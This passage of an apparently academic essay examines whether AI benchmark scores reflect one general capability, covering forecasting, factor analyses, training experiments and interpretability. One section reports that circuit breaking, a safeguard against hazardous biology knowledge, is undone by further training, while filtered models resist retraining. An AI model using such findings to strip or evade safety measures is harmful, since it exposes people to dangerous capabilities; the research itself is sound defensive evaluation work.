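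This is good evidence for the instrumentalist, because the general score did better than most of the single tests a forecaster could have used, and it was available for more models. But the random split makes the task easier than real forecasting. A held-out model from mid-2024 has older and newer neighbours among the models used to fit the line, so the forecaster is filling a gap between known points. Ho and colleagues also do not report how well release date alone would have done. It might have done quite well, since newer models tend to have both higher general scores and longer time horizons.

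Small errors in capability also become large errors in hours. The fitted line is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

so overestimating C by 0.1, roughly two months of progress, raises the predicted time horizon by about 45%.

To check the influence of benchmarks that developers may have trained their models to do well on, Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks for which a leading developer had published results with ten for which none had. Capability estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to between two and three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size. The score therefore does not seem to depend heavily on the tests that developers publicise, although a comparison of 19 benchmarks could miss a moderate effect.

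### How the forecast for 2028 is doing

Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. They extended this trend for three years to project a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which they translated into a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% range 2.6 to 30).

Part of the forecast period has now passed. The forecast implies a level of about 2.75 in October 2025 and 3.35 in November 2026. The two models that set the scale are 20 points apart on the public index and 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit equals about 24 points. This puts the forecast for November 2026 at about 167. The record that month was 174, which is ahead of the forecast by roughly half a year of progress at the predicted rate. Even the fastest rate in the 95% range would have given about 170. The comparison is approximate because Epoch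 AI has since added benchmarks and changed how it fits the index.

The result for time horizons is similar. The trend and the fitted line together imply a horizon of about 8.6 hours for February 2026. METR estimated a horizon of 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released that month. The forecast has the horizon doubling about every four months, so it was roughly two months behind.

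The method underestimated progress in both cases, as it had in the earlier trial from September 2024. A forecaster who relied on the index would still have had a fairly good idea of the coming year's progress. But this success mainly shows that developers kept improving their models at a similar or slightly faster pace. It gives little information about whether one number can predict how a particular model will do on a particular task.

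### Economic benchmarks as a held-out test

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examines that question with much newer models. The data come from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs all its tests in the same way. After excluding entries with too few scores, Zhu had 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

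Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning that they imitate paid work or the use of software tools:

- GDPval compares models' answers to professional tasks.
- Terminal-Bench v2.1 sets tasks in a computer's command line.
- τ³-Banking requires a model to carry out banking procedures.
- τ²-Bench has a model use tools while it talks to a simulated customer.

Zhu wanted to know whether these benchmarks measure something that academic tests miss. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis, in a plan first saved 59 minutes before capturing the data. Zhu acknowledges that a file's timestamp is weaker evidence than an entry in a public registry.

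#### No separate economic factor

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. Parallel analysis, the rule chosen in advance for deciding how many factors to keep, kept one. The second factor accounted for only as much variation as 0.91 of a benchmark, and it had to exceed 1.57 to be kept, a level that about 5% of random tables of the same size reach. By this rule, the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor, either before or after adjustment for release date.

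Zhu also extracted three factors, although no rule supported that number. The first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the three shared. This fell to 59.6% after Zhu removed the part of each score that followed release date. The 95% interval for the change includes zero, running from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3. With only one configuration per underlying model, the fall was 24.1 points. Release date explains about half the variation in the first factor, but the sample is too small to show how much of the factor's dominance comes from date.

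In the three-factor version, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor. So did a knowledge test that penalises invented answers and an older version of Terminal-Bench that Zhu had classed as scientific coding. "Economic" is therefore a doubtful name for what these tests have in common.

#### What predicted the held-out scores

Zhu next treated one economic benchmark at a time as unknown and predicted it from the other 11 benchmarks. Zhu fitted a statistical relationship to four-fifths of the configurations, used it to predict the results of the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every configuration had a prediction. Zhu recalculated the factors each time so the held-out results could not influence them. The table gives the average accuracy across the four economic benchmarks.

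| Information used | Share of held-out variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 46% |
| Average score on the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| First of three factors | 11% |
| All three factors | 81% |
| All three factors and details of the model | 80% |

The average score is the fair test of how well a single number predicts, although one passage of Zhu's methods describes the first factor as the baseline. The first factor predicts badly because Zhu rotated the three factors, which spreads the general variation across them. Using three factors raises accuracy from 77% with the average score to 81%, but a reader who mistook the first factor for the general score would think the increase was from 11%.

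An average of 11 benchmark scores therefore predicted results on a 12th fairly well. A model's release timing and size alone could explain 46%, so the benchmarks added about 31 percentage points. That gain is useful, but much smaller than the 77% figure suggests on its own.

#### Why the advantage of several factors is uncertain

Compared with the average score, three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 in standardised units (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth. Predictions improved for GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 and τ³-Banking, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. Predictions for the other eight benchmarks improved slightly more on average than those for the economic ones, so the extra information was not specifically about economic work.

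These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that limits the size of the weights. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of thresholds and predict the average result within each group. The single average beat the three factors on all four economic benchmarks under both tree methods. The gap in mean squared error was 0.23 for one method and 0.18 for the other, several times the three factors' advantage under ridge regression. Zhu gives more weight to the linear results because the tree methods were less accurate with either kind of input, and 96 cases are not many for learning thresholds on three factors. That is reasonable, but the plan had not specified a method, so an instrumentalist who prefers several numbers is relying on a choice made after the plan was written.

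The finding that one factor is enough is consistent with three factors predicting better. Parallel analysis requires an extra factor to be stronger than chance patterns across the whole table, but an extra factor can improve a prediction if it contains even a little useful information about one benchmark. Prediction accuracy, whether from one number or three, is therefore poor evidence of how many separate traits models have.

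Zhu's test is also easier than predicting a new kind of ability. When Terminal-Bench v2.1 was the target, the predictors included a harder related benchmark and the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu did not try withholding all the economic benchmarks at once. The statistical method was also fitted to most other configurations' scores on the target, so it could estimate how that benchmark relates to the others. Nobody can do this for a test that no model has taken.

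### Whether prediction favours one number or several

Before the ECI existed, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reduced benchmark scores to a few principal components and used them for prediction. Within a family of models built in the same way, these components rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Forecasters could therefore use public results to study how performance changes with scale, without training a series of new models. The predictions included results on tasks that require a model to take a series of actions. This early success relied on a small set of components, so it supports using summary scores in general but not using just one.

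A four-axis version of the ECI, built in August 2026, gives each model four abilities instead of one and each benchmark four loadings. The equation weights the abilities by those loadings and adds them up before applying the S-curve. The axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. In a cross-validation that predicted each score from the rest, four axes did better than one by about 30 times the standard error of the difference.

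Part of that advantage comes from including human test-takers, who find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science questions hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. One axis cannot represent both orderings, so a large gain from adding axes was almost guaranteed. The result does not show that four axes would help equally in comparing AI models with one another.

The four-axis version also needed assumptions beyond the benchmark scores. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the same program produced different sets of axes. The runs produced the same set only after the researchers required experts to be at least as good as less skilled people on every axis and assumed that each new release in a series of models would probably improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. Recent models lacked scores on most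 of the older question-answering tests, so their positions on the axis for those tests came mainly from the assumptions.

Estimating several abilities takes more data than estimating one. Suppose a model has 12 benchmark scores, each with an independent error of 10 points. The average of all 12 has an error of 10/√12, or about 2.9 points. If an analyst divides the scores equally among four abilities, each estimate uses three scores and has an error of 10/√3, or about 5.8 points. The four estimates are more useful than the average if the model's abilities differ by much more than 6 points. If they differ by only 2 or 3, the average probably estimates each ability better. A new model with only four scores, one for each ability, would have an error of 10 points on every estimate.

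An instrumentalist, who judges scores by how well they predict, therefore has no reason to favor a single general score by default and should choose the number of scores to suit the task and the data. One score makes sense for a new model with few results, or for comparing models released years apart. Several are likely to help when a forecaster has many results and wants to predict something close to a model's known strength, such as a Claude model's performance on a programming test.

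### Predicting success on a single question

All these methods summarise results on whole benchmarks, but a user may want to know whether a model will succeed at one particular task. DeepSeek-R1 answers 79.8% of questions correctly on AIME, a mathematics competition, but using that figure to predict success on each question would mean assigning the same chance to an easy question and a very hard one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; later version in *Nature*, 2026) addresses this with a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels).

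In ADeLe, a language model rates each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, understanding other people's beliefs or knowledge of a particular field. It follows scoring instructions that Zhou and colleagues wrote for each kind, and its ratings run from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for an extreme one. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks this way and gave the questions to 15 language models. They then estimated 18 abilities for each model, on the same scales as the demands, from how its success changed as each demand rose.

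A single score can hide a weakness that matters for a particular question. In one example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25, so a forecaster who looked only at averages would expect success. A forecaster who compared each scale would expect failure, because the question demands a level of 4 on the second scale, where the model has only 2, and its surplus on the other scales does not make up for the shortfall.

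To make predictions, Zhou and colleagues recommend training a separate statistical model, called an assessor, on an AI model's past successes and failures. The assessor estimates the AI model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's rated demands. They report that assessors predicted success on individual questions better than either a predictor based on numerical representations of each question's text or a language model fine-tuned for the task. The advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks left out of the assessor's training.

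An ordinary general score is least helpful for tasks that no model has attempted. A forecaster using the ECI needs other models' results on a benchmark to estimate the benchmark's difficulty. With ADeLe, a forecaster can rate the demands of a new task before any model attempts it. Unlike factor scores, ADeLe's estimates of a model's abilities also do not depend on which other models are in the sample.

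However, these predictions depend on the rated demands including whatever makes the new task difficult. The first version covers only text, so it has no scale for handling laboratory equipment or noticing that a cell culture looks unhealthy. A question could also receive ordinary ratings on all 18 scales and still depend on an obscure fact that few models know. Good predictions on new benchmarks make such failures less likely for written tasks, but give little assurance about very different tasks.

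Some of the accuracy also comes from features of the questions that have little to do with ability. Zhou and colleagues rate how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised a familiar one, and how much material it contains, since a question with ten easy sums gives ten chances to make a mistake. They also estimate how hard the answer is to guess, since multiple-choice answers are easy to guess. They expect these features to account for an important part of how predictable a model's success is.

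Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal, meaning that a model fails because a particular ability is too low for the task. The predictions alone do not establish this. A high rating for logical reasoning might predict failure because questions that require more of it are also long or poorly represented in the training data, and the ratings for different demands are moderately correlated. To test the causal claim, a researcher would have to change one demand while holding the others constant, or improve one ability and see whether the expected failures disappear. For an instrumentalist, ADeLe is still a promising alternative to the general score because it gives predictions in cases where the general score gives none.

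### Why predictions weaken among similar models

Both the 0.85 for time horizons and the 77% for economic benchmarks come from samples of models that differ widely. A buyer usually chooses among a few strong models released at about the same time. Such models differ less, so the correlation between the general score and another test will be lower among them even if the relationship between the two is the same, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

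Suppose the general score has a correlation of 0.9 with some new test across all models, and both have a variance of 1. The general score then accounts for 0.9², or 0.81, of the variance in the test. The other 0.19 comes from specific skills and measurement error. Now take a group of models whose general scores have only 30% of the original spread, measured by the standard deviation:

1. The variance of the general score in this group is 0.3², or 0.09.
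2. The part of the test's variance that follows the general score falls to 0.81 × 0.09, or about 0.073.
3. The other part is still 0.19, so the total variance is about 0.263.
4. The general score now accounts for 0.073/0.263, or about 28%, of the variance.
5. The correlation is the square root of that share, or about 0.53.

The strength of the correlation matters a lot to a buyer choosing between models. If the scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.9, then for two models chosen at random, the one with the higher general score also does better on the new test about 86% of the time. At a correlation of 0.53, this falls to about 68%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

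The general score predicts each model's result as accurately as before. If results on the new test have a standard deviation of 20 points in the full sample, the typical error is √0.19 × 20, or about 9 points, in both groups. That is small enough for a useful forecast in the full sample. In the narrow group, the standard deviation is only about 10 points, so the forecast is barely better than assuming that every model will get the group's average.

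By the same calculation, with 30% of the original spread, a published R² of 0.85 would fall to about 0.34, and Zhu's 77% to about 23%. The spread among frontier models is often that narrow or narrower. Ho and colleagues found that their ten strongest models were within about 0.2 units of one another, while the well-known models they list ranged from 1.40 to 2.65.

Range restriction can also mislead critics of general scores. The correlation can be low among this month's best models because their scores are close together, even if the general score predicts as accurately as before. To show that it predicts less well, a critic would need evidence that the typical error has grown, or that the correlation has fallen by more than the narrower spread implies. A high correlation across several years of models also does not show that the score can rank the current leaders.

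### Which forecasts need equal intervals

Some forecasts also depend on how the scale is spaced. Epoch AI treats a gain of 10 points as equally impressive anywhere on the ECI. Critics object that benchmark scores cannot establish this, because a scale with different spacing would fit those scores just as well.

Benchmark results cannot be used to tell whether capability is rising linearly or exponentially. If each capability C is replaced with B = e^C, and C is replaced with ln B in the equation behind the ECI, every predicted benchmark score and every ranking stays the same, because ln B equals C. But steady progress of 0.55 units a year on the old scale becomes growth of 73% a year on the new one.

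The distances between ECI scores depend on the assumption that the same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched, describes every benchmark. Ho and colleagues also tried a curve that rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and is flat outside that range. It predicted about as well, with a mean squared error of 0.0095 compared with 0.0098 for the S-curve. Raising a benchmark score from 88% to 98% takes the same gain in capability as raising it from 50% to 60% on the straight line, but nearly five times as much on the S-curve. Predictive accuracy gives an instrumentalist almost no reason to prefer one set of distances to the other.

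The objection does not affect forecasts of benchmark scores within the range of past results, because the predictions stay the same if the spacing between general scores changes and the curves are adjusted to match. It does not affect claims about time lags either. Whether open models now match the best model of six months ago depends only on dates and on which model is stronger.

Extrapolation is more vulnerable to the choice of scale, and the risk grows with the length of the forecast. In the trend of Ho and colleagues, capability rises from 2.20 in October 2024 to 2.75 in October 2025. A straight line through these values gives 3.30 in October 2026 and 4.40 in October 2028. On the exponential scale, the first two values are 9.0 and 15.6, and a straight line through them gives 22.3 and 35.5 for the same later dates, which convert back to 3.10 and 3.57 on the original scale. The two forecasts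 differ by about four months of progress for 2026 and by a year and a half for 2028.

An instrumentalist can answer that the ECI is the best of these scales for forecasting, judging by past results. The best models' scores on it have followed a fairly straight line, so it is sensible to extrapolate them whether or not the ECI's units are equal amounts of anything. This is a good defence of the forecast, but it depends on the pattern continuing. Benchmark designers keep adding harder tests for the newest models, and a change in the kinds of tests they build could bend the line even if developers kept progressing at the same rate.

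The relative size of jumps between models depends on the scale used for the score. With older data included, Ho and colleagues put an early version of GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61, so the second jump looks more than 50% larger than the first. Replacing each score C with −e^(−C) keeps the models in the same order but makes the jumps 0.17 and 0.12, so the first is now larger.

Claims that progress has sped up also depend on the chosen scale. Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain of the best models roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. Their detection method is not very reliable, since it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. Even a perfect method would only detect an acceleration on the chosen scale, and it could disappear on another scale that ranks the models the same way. A forecaster can avoid this problem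 by predicting something with its own unit, such as the hours of human work a model can complete, but doubling the hours need not mean doubling the capability.

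## What training interventions and studies of model internals show

If general capability causes benchmark scores, then changing a model's general capability should change its scores. Nobody could test this on the schoolchildren in Spearman's study, but researchers can retrain an AI model, withhold part of its training data, or disable part of its network, and then run the benchmarks again.

Realists need to show that changing one resource inside a model changes its scores on unrelated tasks, and that differences in that resource account for the score differences between models. The two effects should also be similar in size. Suppose models with one more unit of some resource score 8 points higher on average across many tests. If adding a unit to a single model raises its scores by about 8 points, the resource probably explains the gap. If it raises them by only 1 point, most of the gap comes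 from something that tends to accompany the resource, such as more training data.

### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model on mathematics only and tested them on 12 benchmarks, eight of them in other subjects. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. They trained another by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model.

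| Benchmark | Content | Before (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics tests | Average score | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
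| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented claims | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score. The average gain was 26 points in mathematics and 14 points on the eight benchmarks outside it. Nearly half of the gain outside mathematics came from ACPBench, and the other seven benchmarks gained an average of 8 points.

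The jump on ACPBench probably has little to do with mathematical ability. Huan and colleagues trained a third copy to imitate solutions that the larger model wrote without its extended reasoning. This copy gained less than 5 points in mathematics, yet its ACPBench score rose to 69.3%, the highest of any copy. It may only have learned to give answers in a form that the scoring program accepts. It got worse at programming and medicine, but still scored 741% on the index of transfer to other reasoning tasks, which divides the average proportional gain on those tasks by the average proportional gain in mathematics. A score that starts as low as ACPBench's 10.7% can grow several times over and outweigh the other changes in the average.

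The imitation results are hard to reconcile with a simple one-trait account. Imitation improved mathematics by 22 points, almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but lowered six of the other eight scores. If both methods had improved mathematics by raising a general trait, both should have helped elsewhere. However, some of the lower scores may reflect a change in answer format rather than a loss of ability. The imitation-trained model scored about 2% on two tests, probably because it had stopped answering in the expected form.

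Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method shifted the model's internal representations. On mathematics questions, the average shift was 8.5 units after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation. But the size of the shift does not explain the damage very well. On the last four benchmarks in the table, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, while the average scores were 53.2% and 21.1%. The third copy shifted by 113.7 units on those benchmarks and still did better than the second.

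Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains to other subjects, and models trained by reinforcement learning transferred more than models trained by imitation. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) is less favourable to reinforcement learning. It found that the scores of models trained that way dropped markedly between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME competition, while those of models trained by imitation held up better. In the controlled experiment, however, scores fell by similar amounts under both methods, from 55.7% to 38.0% with reinforcement learning and from 52.0% to 37.0% with imitation. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) mostly supports the view that gains transfer, and adds that continued pretraining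 on mathematics can also improve general reasoning.

These experiments count against the strictest version of what Epoch AI calls the contingent world, in which every ability takes separate work. They do not establish that a single trait underlies these abilities, because overlapping elements of the kind Thomson proposed, such as a habit of writing out steps and checking them, would produce the same gains.

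A better test would be to compare the effects of training on different subjects. If the gains come through one trait, training on medicine should improve programming, law and planning in roughly the same proportions as training on mathematics does. If mathematics mainly improves programming while medicine mainly improves law, the gains come through separate links between subjects.

### A causal order inferred from thousands of models

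Retraining a model for every possible link would be expensive. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues instead tried to infer the links from existing scores. They used causal representation learning, a family of methods for identifying hidden causes, and how those causes affect one another, by comparing how scores vary in different groups.

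Jin and colleagues used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A strong base model raises all the scores of the models derived from it, which can make abilities look connected when they are not. The researchers therefore analysed each base model's descendants as a separate group and looked for one causal order that would fit every group, though the strength of each link could differ. They found three capabilities. General problem-solving influences instruction-following, which in turn influences advanced mathematics.

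A general capability comes first in the order, as a realist would hope, but the order depends on assumptions, including that capabilities combine linearly and that mostly independent influences act on each of them. The order fitted the descendants of only four base models. The descendants of a fifth, Qwen2-7B, did not follow it, and the fitted relationships between capabilities and benchmarks were sometimes poor for others. The method also cannot fully separate a later capability from the earlier ones, so the strength of each arrow depends partly on how the analyst separates them.

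Jin and colleagues checked one arrow by experiment. They trained base models on IFEval, the instruction-following test, and measured the change in mathematics:

| Base model | Change in IFEval (points) | Change in mathematics (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +38 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +17 | +5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +19 | +3 |
| Gemma-2-9B (not one of the four) | +47 | −1 |

The researchers take the results as evidence that better instruction-following improves mathematics. But their fitted model for Llama-3-8B implies that each point gained in instruction-following adds about 0.27 points in mathematics. A 38-point gain in instruction-following should therefore have raised the mathematics score by roughly 10 points, but the score did not rise. Instruction-tuned models on the leaderboard do show larger gains in mathematics, but their developers may also have changed much else.

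A realist most needs an experiment that raises general problem-solving alone, and the paper has none. The nearest evidence is a correlation between pretraining compute and scores on BIG-Bench Hard, the benchmark most closely tied to that capability. A curve based on compute, adjusted for fine-tuning, accounts for 57% of the variation in those scores. Compute is a plausible cause of general performance, but developers use it to train larger networks on more data, so the correlation does not identify a resource inside the model.

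### Disabling the weights behind an ability

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recalling details from a passage, and had a language model write 2,000 questions for each. They then estimated which of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, mattered most for each set of questions. They set about the top 1% of weights to zero, one ability at a time, and measured how much the model's scores fell on ten standard benchmarks.

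Most benchmarks depended on several of the ten abilities, and one programming benchmark depended on nearly all of them. Some tests' labels poorly described what the tests required. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, disabling the weights for quantitative reasoning lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, from 77.3% to 74.2%, a relative drop of 4%. The score on a test of factual questions fell from 17.9% to 13.6%, a relative drop of 24%.

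This looks more like Thomson's overlapping elements than like a separate module for each ability. How much we can infer from it about a general trait depends on how much the ten sets of weights overlap. If the same weights ranked highly for every ability, they might be a shared resource.

Kim and colleagues also tried including the attention weights, which let a model connect one part of a text with another. Disabling the top 1% of this larger set reduced the arithmetic score to 9% and the factual score to under 2%. Although scores fell on unrelated tasks, the model could also no longer write coherent text, so the shared drop does not show that these weights determine how capable a model is.

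### Taking hazardous knowledge out of a model

An earlier section described a hypothetical developer who removes virology from a model's training data and finds that its general score stays high. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on the full data, and others were trained on data from which a filter had removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats. The stronger version of the filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, including some harmless biology.

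The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. The unfiltered model scored about 50%, which is well above the 25% expected from guessing but only slightly above the 46% from always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they scored each possible answer separately, so the model could not compare the options.

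The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on questions about other subjects, everyday physical reasoning, and text comprehension. The filter had therefore removed much of one kind of knowledge while barely affecting general performance.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which alters a finished model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual internal activity. Circuit breaking also left general scores largely intact. It suppressed the multiple-choice answers slightly better than filtering did and the separately scored answers slightly worse. But further training soon undid it, even on harmless encyclopaedia text. Harmless training did not affect the filtered models, and they withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as models treated with the methods applied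 after training. This suggests that circuit breaking mostly hid the knowledge, whereas the filtered models had never learned it.

Filtering is not permanent either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by further training.

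The filtering experiment contradicts the view that one trait alone determines hazardous knowledge. In the equation behind the ECI, two models with the same capability C have the same expected score on a benchmark, whatever its difficulty and slope. The filtered and unfiltered models performed about equally well in general, so they would have nearly the same C, but only the unfiltered model could answer the hazardous questions.

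A realist who believes in a general trait plus specialised knowledge does not have this problem, because a filter could, in Spearman's terms, remove much of the specific part of a score while leaving the common part alone. This account also fits well with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that the filtered models, which had lost the facts, could still read and apply them when given a passage containing the answer.

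That result also limits what we can conclude from the experiment about general capability. WMDP-Bio mainly tests factual knowledge, and a model cannot use reasoning alone to work out the result of an experiment it has never read about. Finding the fault in a failed procedure might depend much more on general ability. The models were also small, and a stronger model might infer more of what a filter removed.

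For an instrumentalist, the experiment shows how a reliable prediction can fail. Suppose that when no developer filters training data, the general score and hazardous knowledge each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.8. Half of the developers, chosen at random, then adopt a filter that lowers hazardous knowledge by 2 standard deviations. The covariance is still 0.8, but the variance of hazardous knowledge rises from 1 to 2, so the correlation falls to 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. A forecaster who did not know which models had filtered data would overestimate hazardous knowledge in some and underestimate it in others. Knowing this would restore the original accuracy.

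### A workspace that many tasks share

The most direct support for realism would be an internal mechanism that models use for many unrelated tasks. Freiesleben objects that researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or a particular landmark, and this was true until recently. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reported a much broader mechanism in Anthropic's Claude models.

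A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in that state would affect the model's chance of producing each word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts to pick out ideas that the model is generally ready to put into words, rather than ideas that affect its wording only in one context. The method turns any internal state into a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations it identifies the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical term for a table of such effects.

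In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but as it did, the words "halfway" and "done" ranked highly in its internals, although neither appeared in the request or the reply.

The J-space holds only a few concepts at a time and plays this role only in some of the model's layers. Its representations connect more broadly with the rest of the network than other representations do. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They compare the J-space to the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the human brain, a hub through which specialised processes share information.

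They also changed the workspace's contents by training a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement. This is good evidence that the contents of the workspace affect behaviour. But a general factor would have to correspond to an amount, such as how much a workspace can hold, and this experiment changed only the contents.

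Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the method is approximate. In its basic form, it misses concepts that take more than one token (a word or piece of a word that a model handles as a unit). Dehaene and Naccache discuss the finding from a neuroscience perspective in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They wrote it after several exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, while the report was still being revised, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is informed scrutiny from outside the company, but it is not an independent replication.

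Even if the finding holds up and every language model has such a workspace, the general factor across models might still measure something else. As in the argument about Einstein, this is because a mechanism can be essential to every model without differing much between them.

A component can contribute heavily to every model's score yet explain little of the variation between models. Suppose each test score is ten times the capacity of a model's workspace, plus a contribution from its training. Capacity averages 5 across models, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the training contribution varies independently of capacity, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Disabling the workspace would lower the average model's score by 50 points on every test, but differences in capacity would produce a standard deviation of only 1 point, or about 1% of the variance in each score. If companies with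 larger budgets improved their training in every subject, the scores would still have a strong general factor, but it would reflect almost none of the differences in workspace capacity.

Models also keep many abilities when researchers suppress the J-space. General factors, by contrast, usually give substantial weight to tests of both knowledge and difficult reasoning. Differences in workspace capacity might explain why some models reason better than others, but not why the same models also know more facts.

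To connect the workspace with the general factor, researchers would have to measure the workspace's capacity in many models and compare it with the models' general scores. No agreed measure of capacity exists. The definition of the J-space limits how many representations can combine at once, and Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of limit somewhat arbitrary. They have published readings from open models, so others could begin this work. Even if the correlation were strong, researchers would need an experiment to test whether capacity itself raises scores, since larger models might have both more capacity and more knowledge. They would have to increase a single model's capacity without teaching it anything new, then check whether its scores rose across subjects by as much as the differences between models imply.

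## Whether general scores have tracked dangerous abilities so far

Researchers have not yet found a mechanism behind the general factor, so anyone who infers a dangerous ability from a general score has to rely on how closely the two have correlated in past models. This inference can fail if general scores poorly predict results on hazard tests, such as an exam on dangerous biology or a simulated network for the model to attack. It can also fail if those results poorly predict the harm someone could do with the model. There is a fair amount of evidence about the first problem, but much less about the second.

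### Hazardous knowledge in the models of 2024

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made an early comparison of general scores and hazard tests. They suspected that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, so they checked how closely common safety benchmarks followed general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests, including school arithmetic, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. As each model's capability score, they used its value on the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

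Three of these benchmarks were the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues later used in their filtering experiment. More capable models tended to score higher on all three. Ren and colleagues reversed the WMDP scores so that a higher number meant a safer model, which made the correlations with general capability negative, at −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity.

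These correlations are about as strong as those of the ordinary tests. A component that accounts for 70.8% of the variation has a typical correlation of √0.708, or 0.84, with the tests that make it up. Hazardous knowledge therefore behaved statistically like a thirteenth capability test. Training compute predicted hazardous knowledge about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 among the 21 models for which Ren and colleagues had compute estimates.

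This is a good result for an instrumentalist, but the conditions favoured a high correlation. WMDP and several of the 12 ordinary tests use multiple-choice questions, so part of the correlation may come from the shared format. The models also ranged widely in size, from half a billion parameters to 70 billion, with some larger mixture-of-experts models. If their general scores were spread only 30% as widely, a correlation of 0.875 would fall to about 0.48, according to the range-restriction calculation in an earlier section. A developer can also break the relationship by filtering hazardous documents out of the training data.

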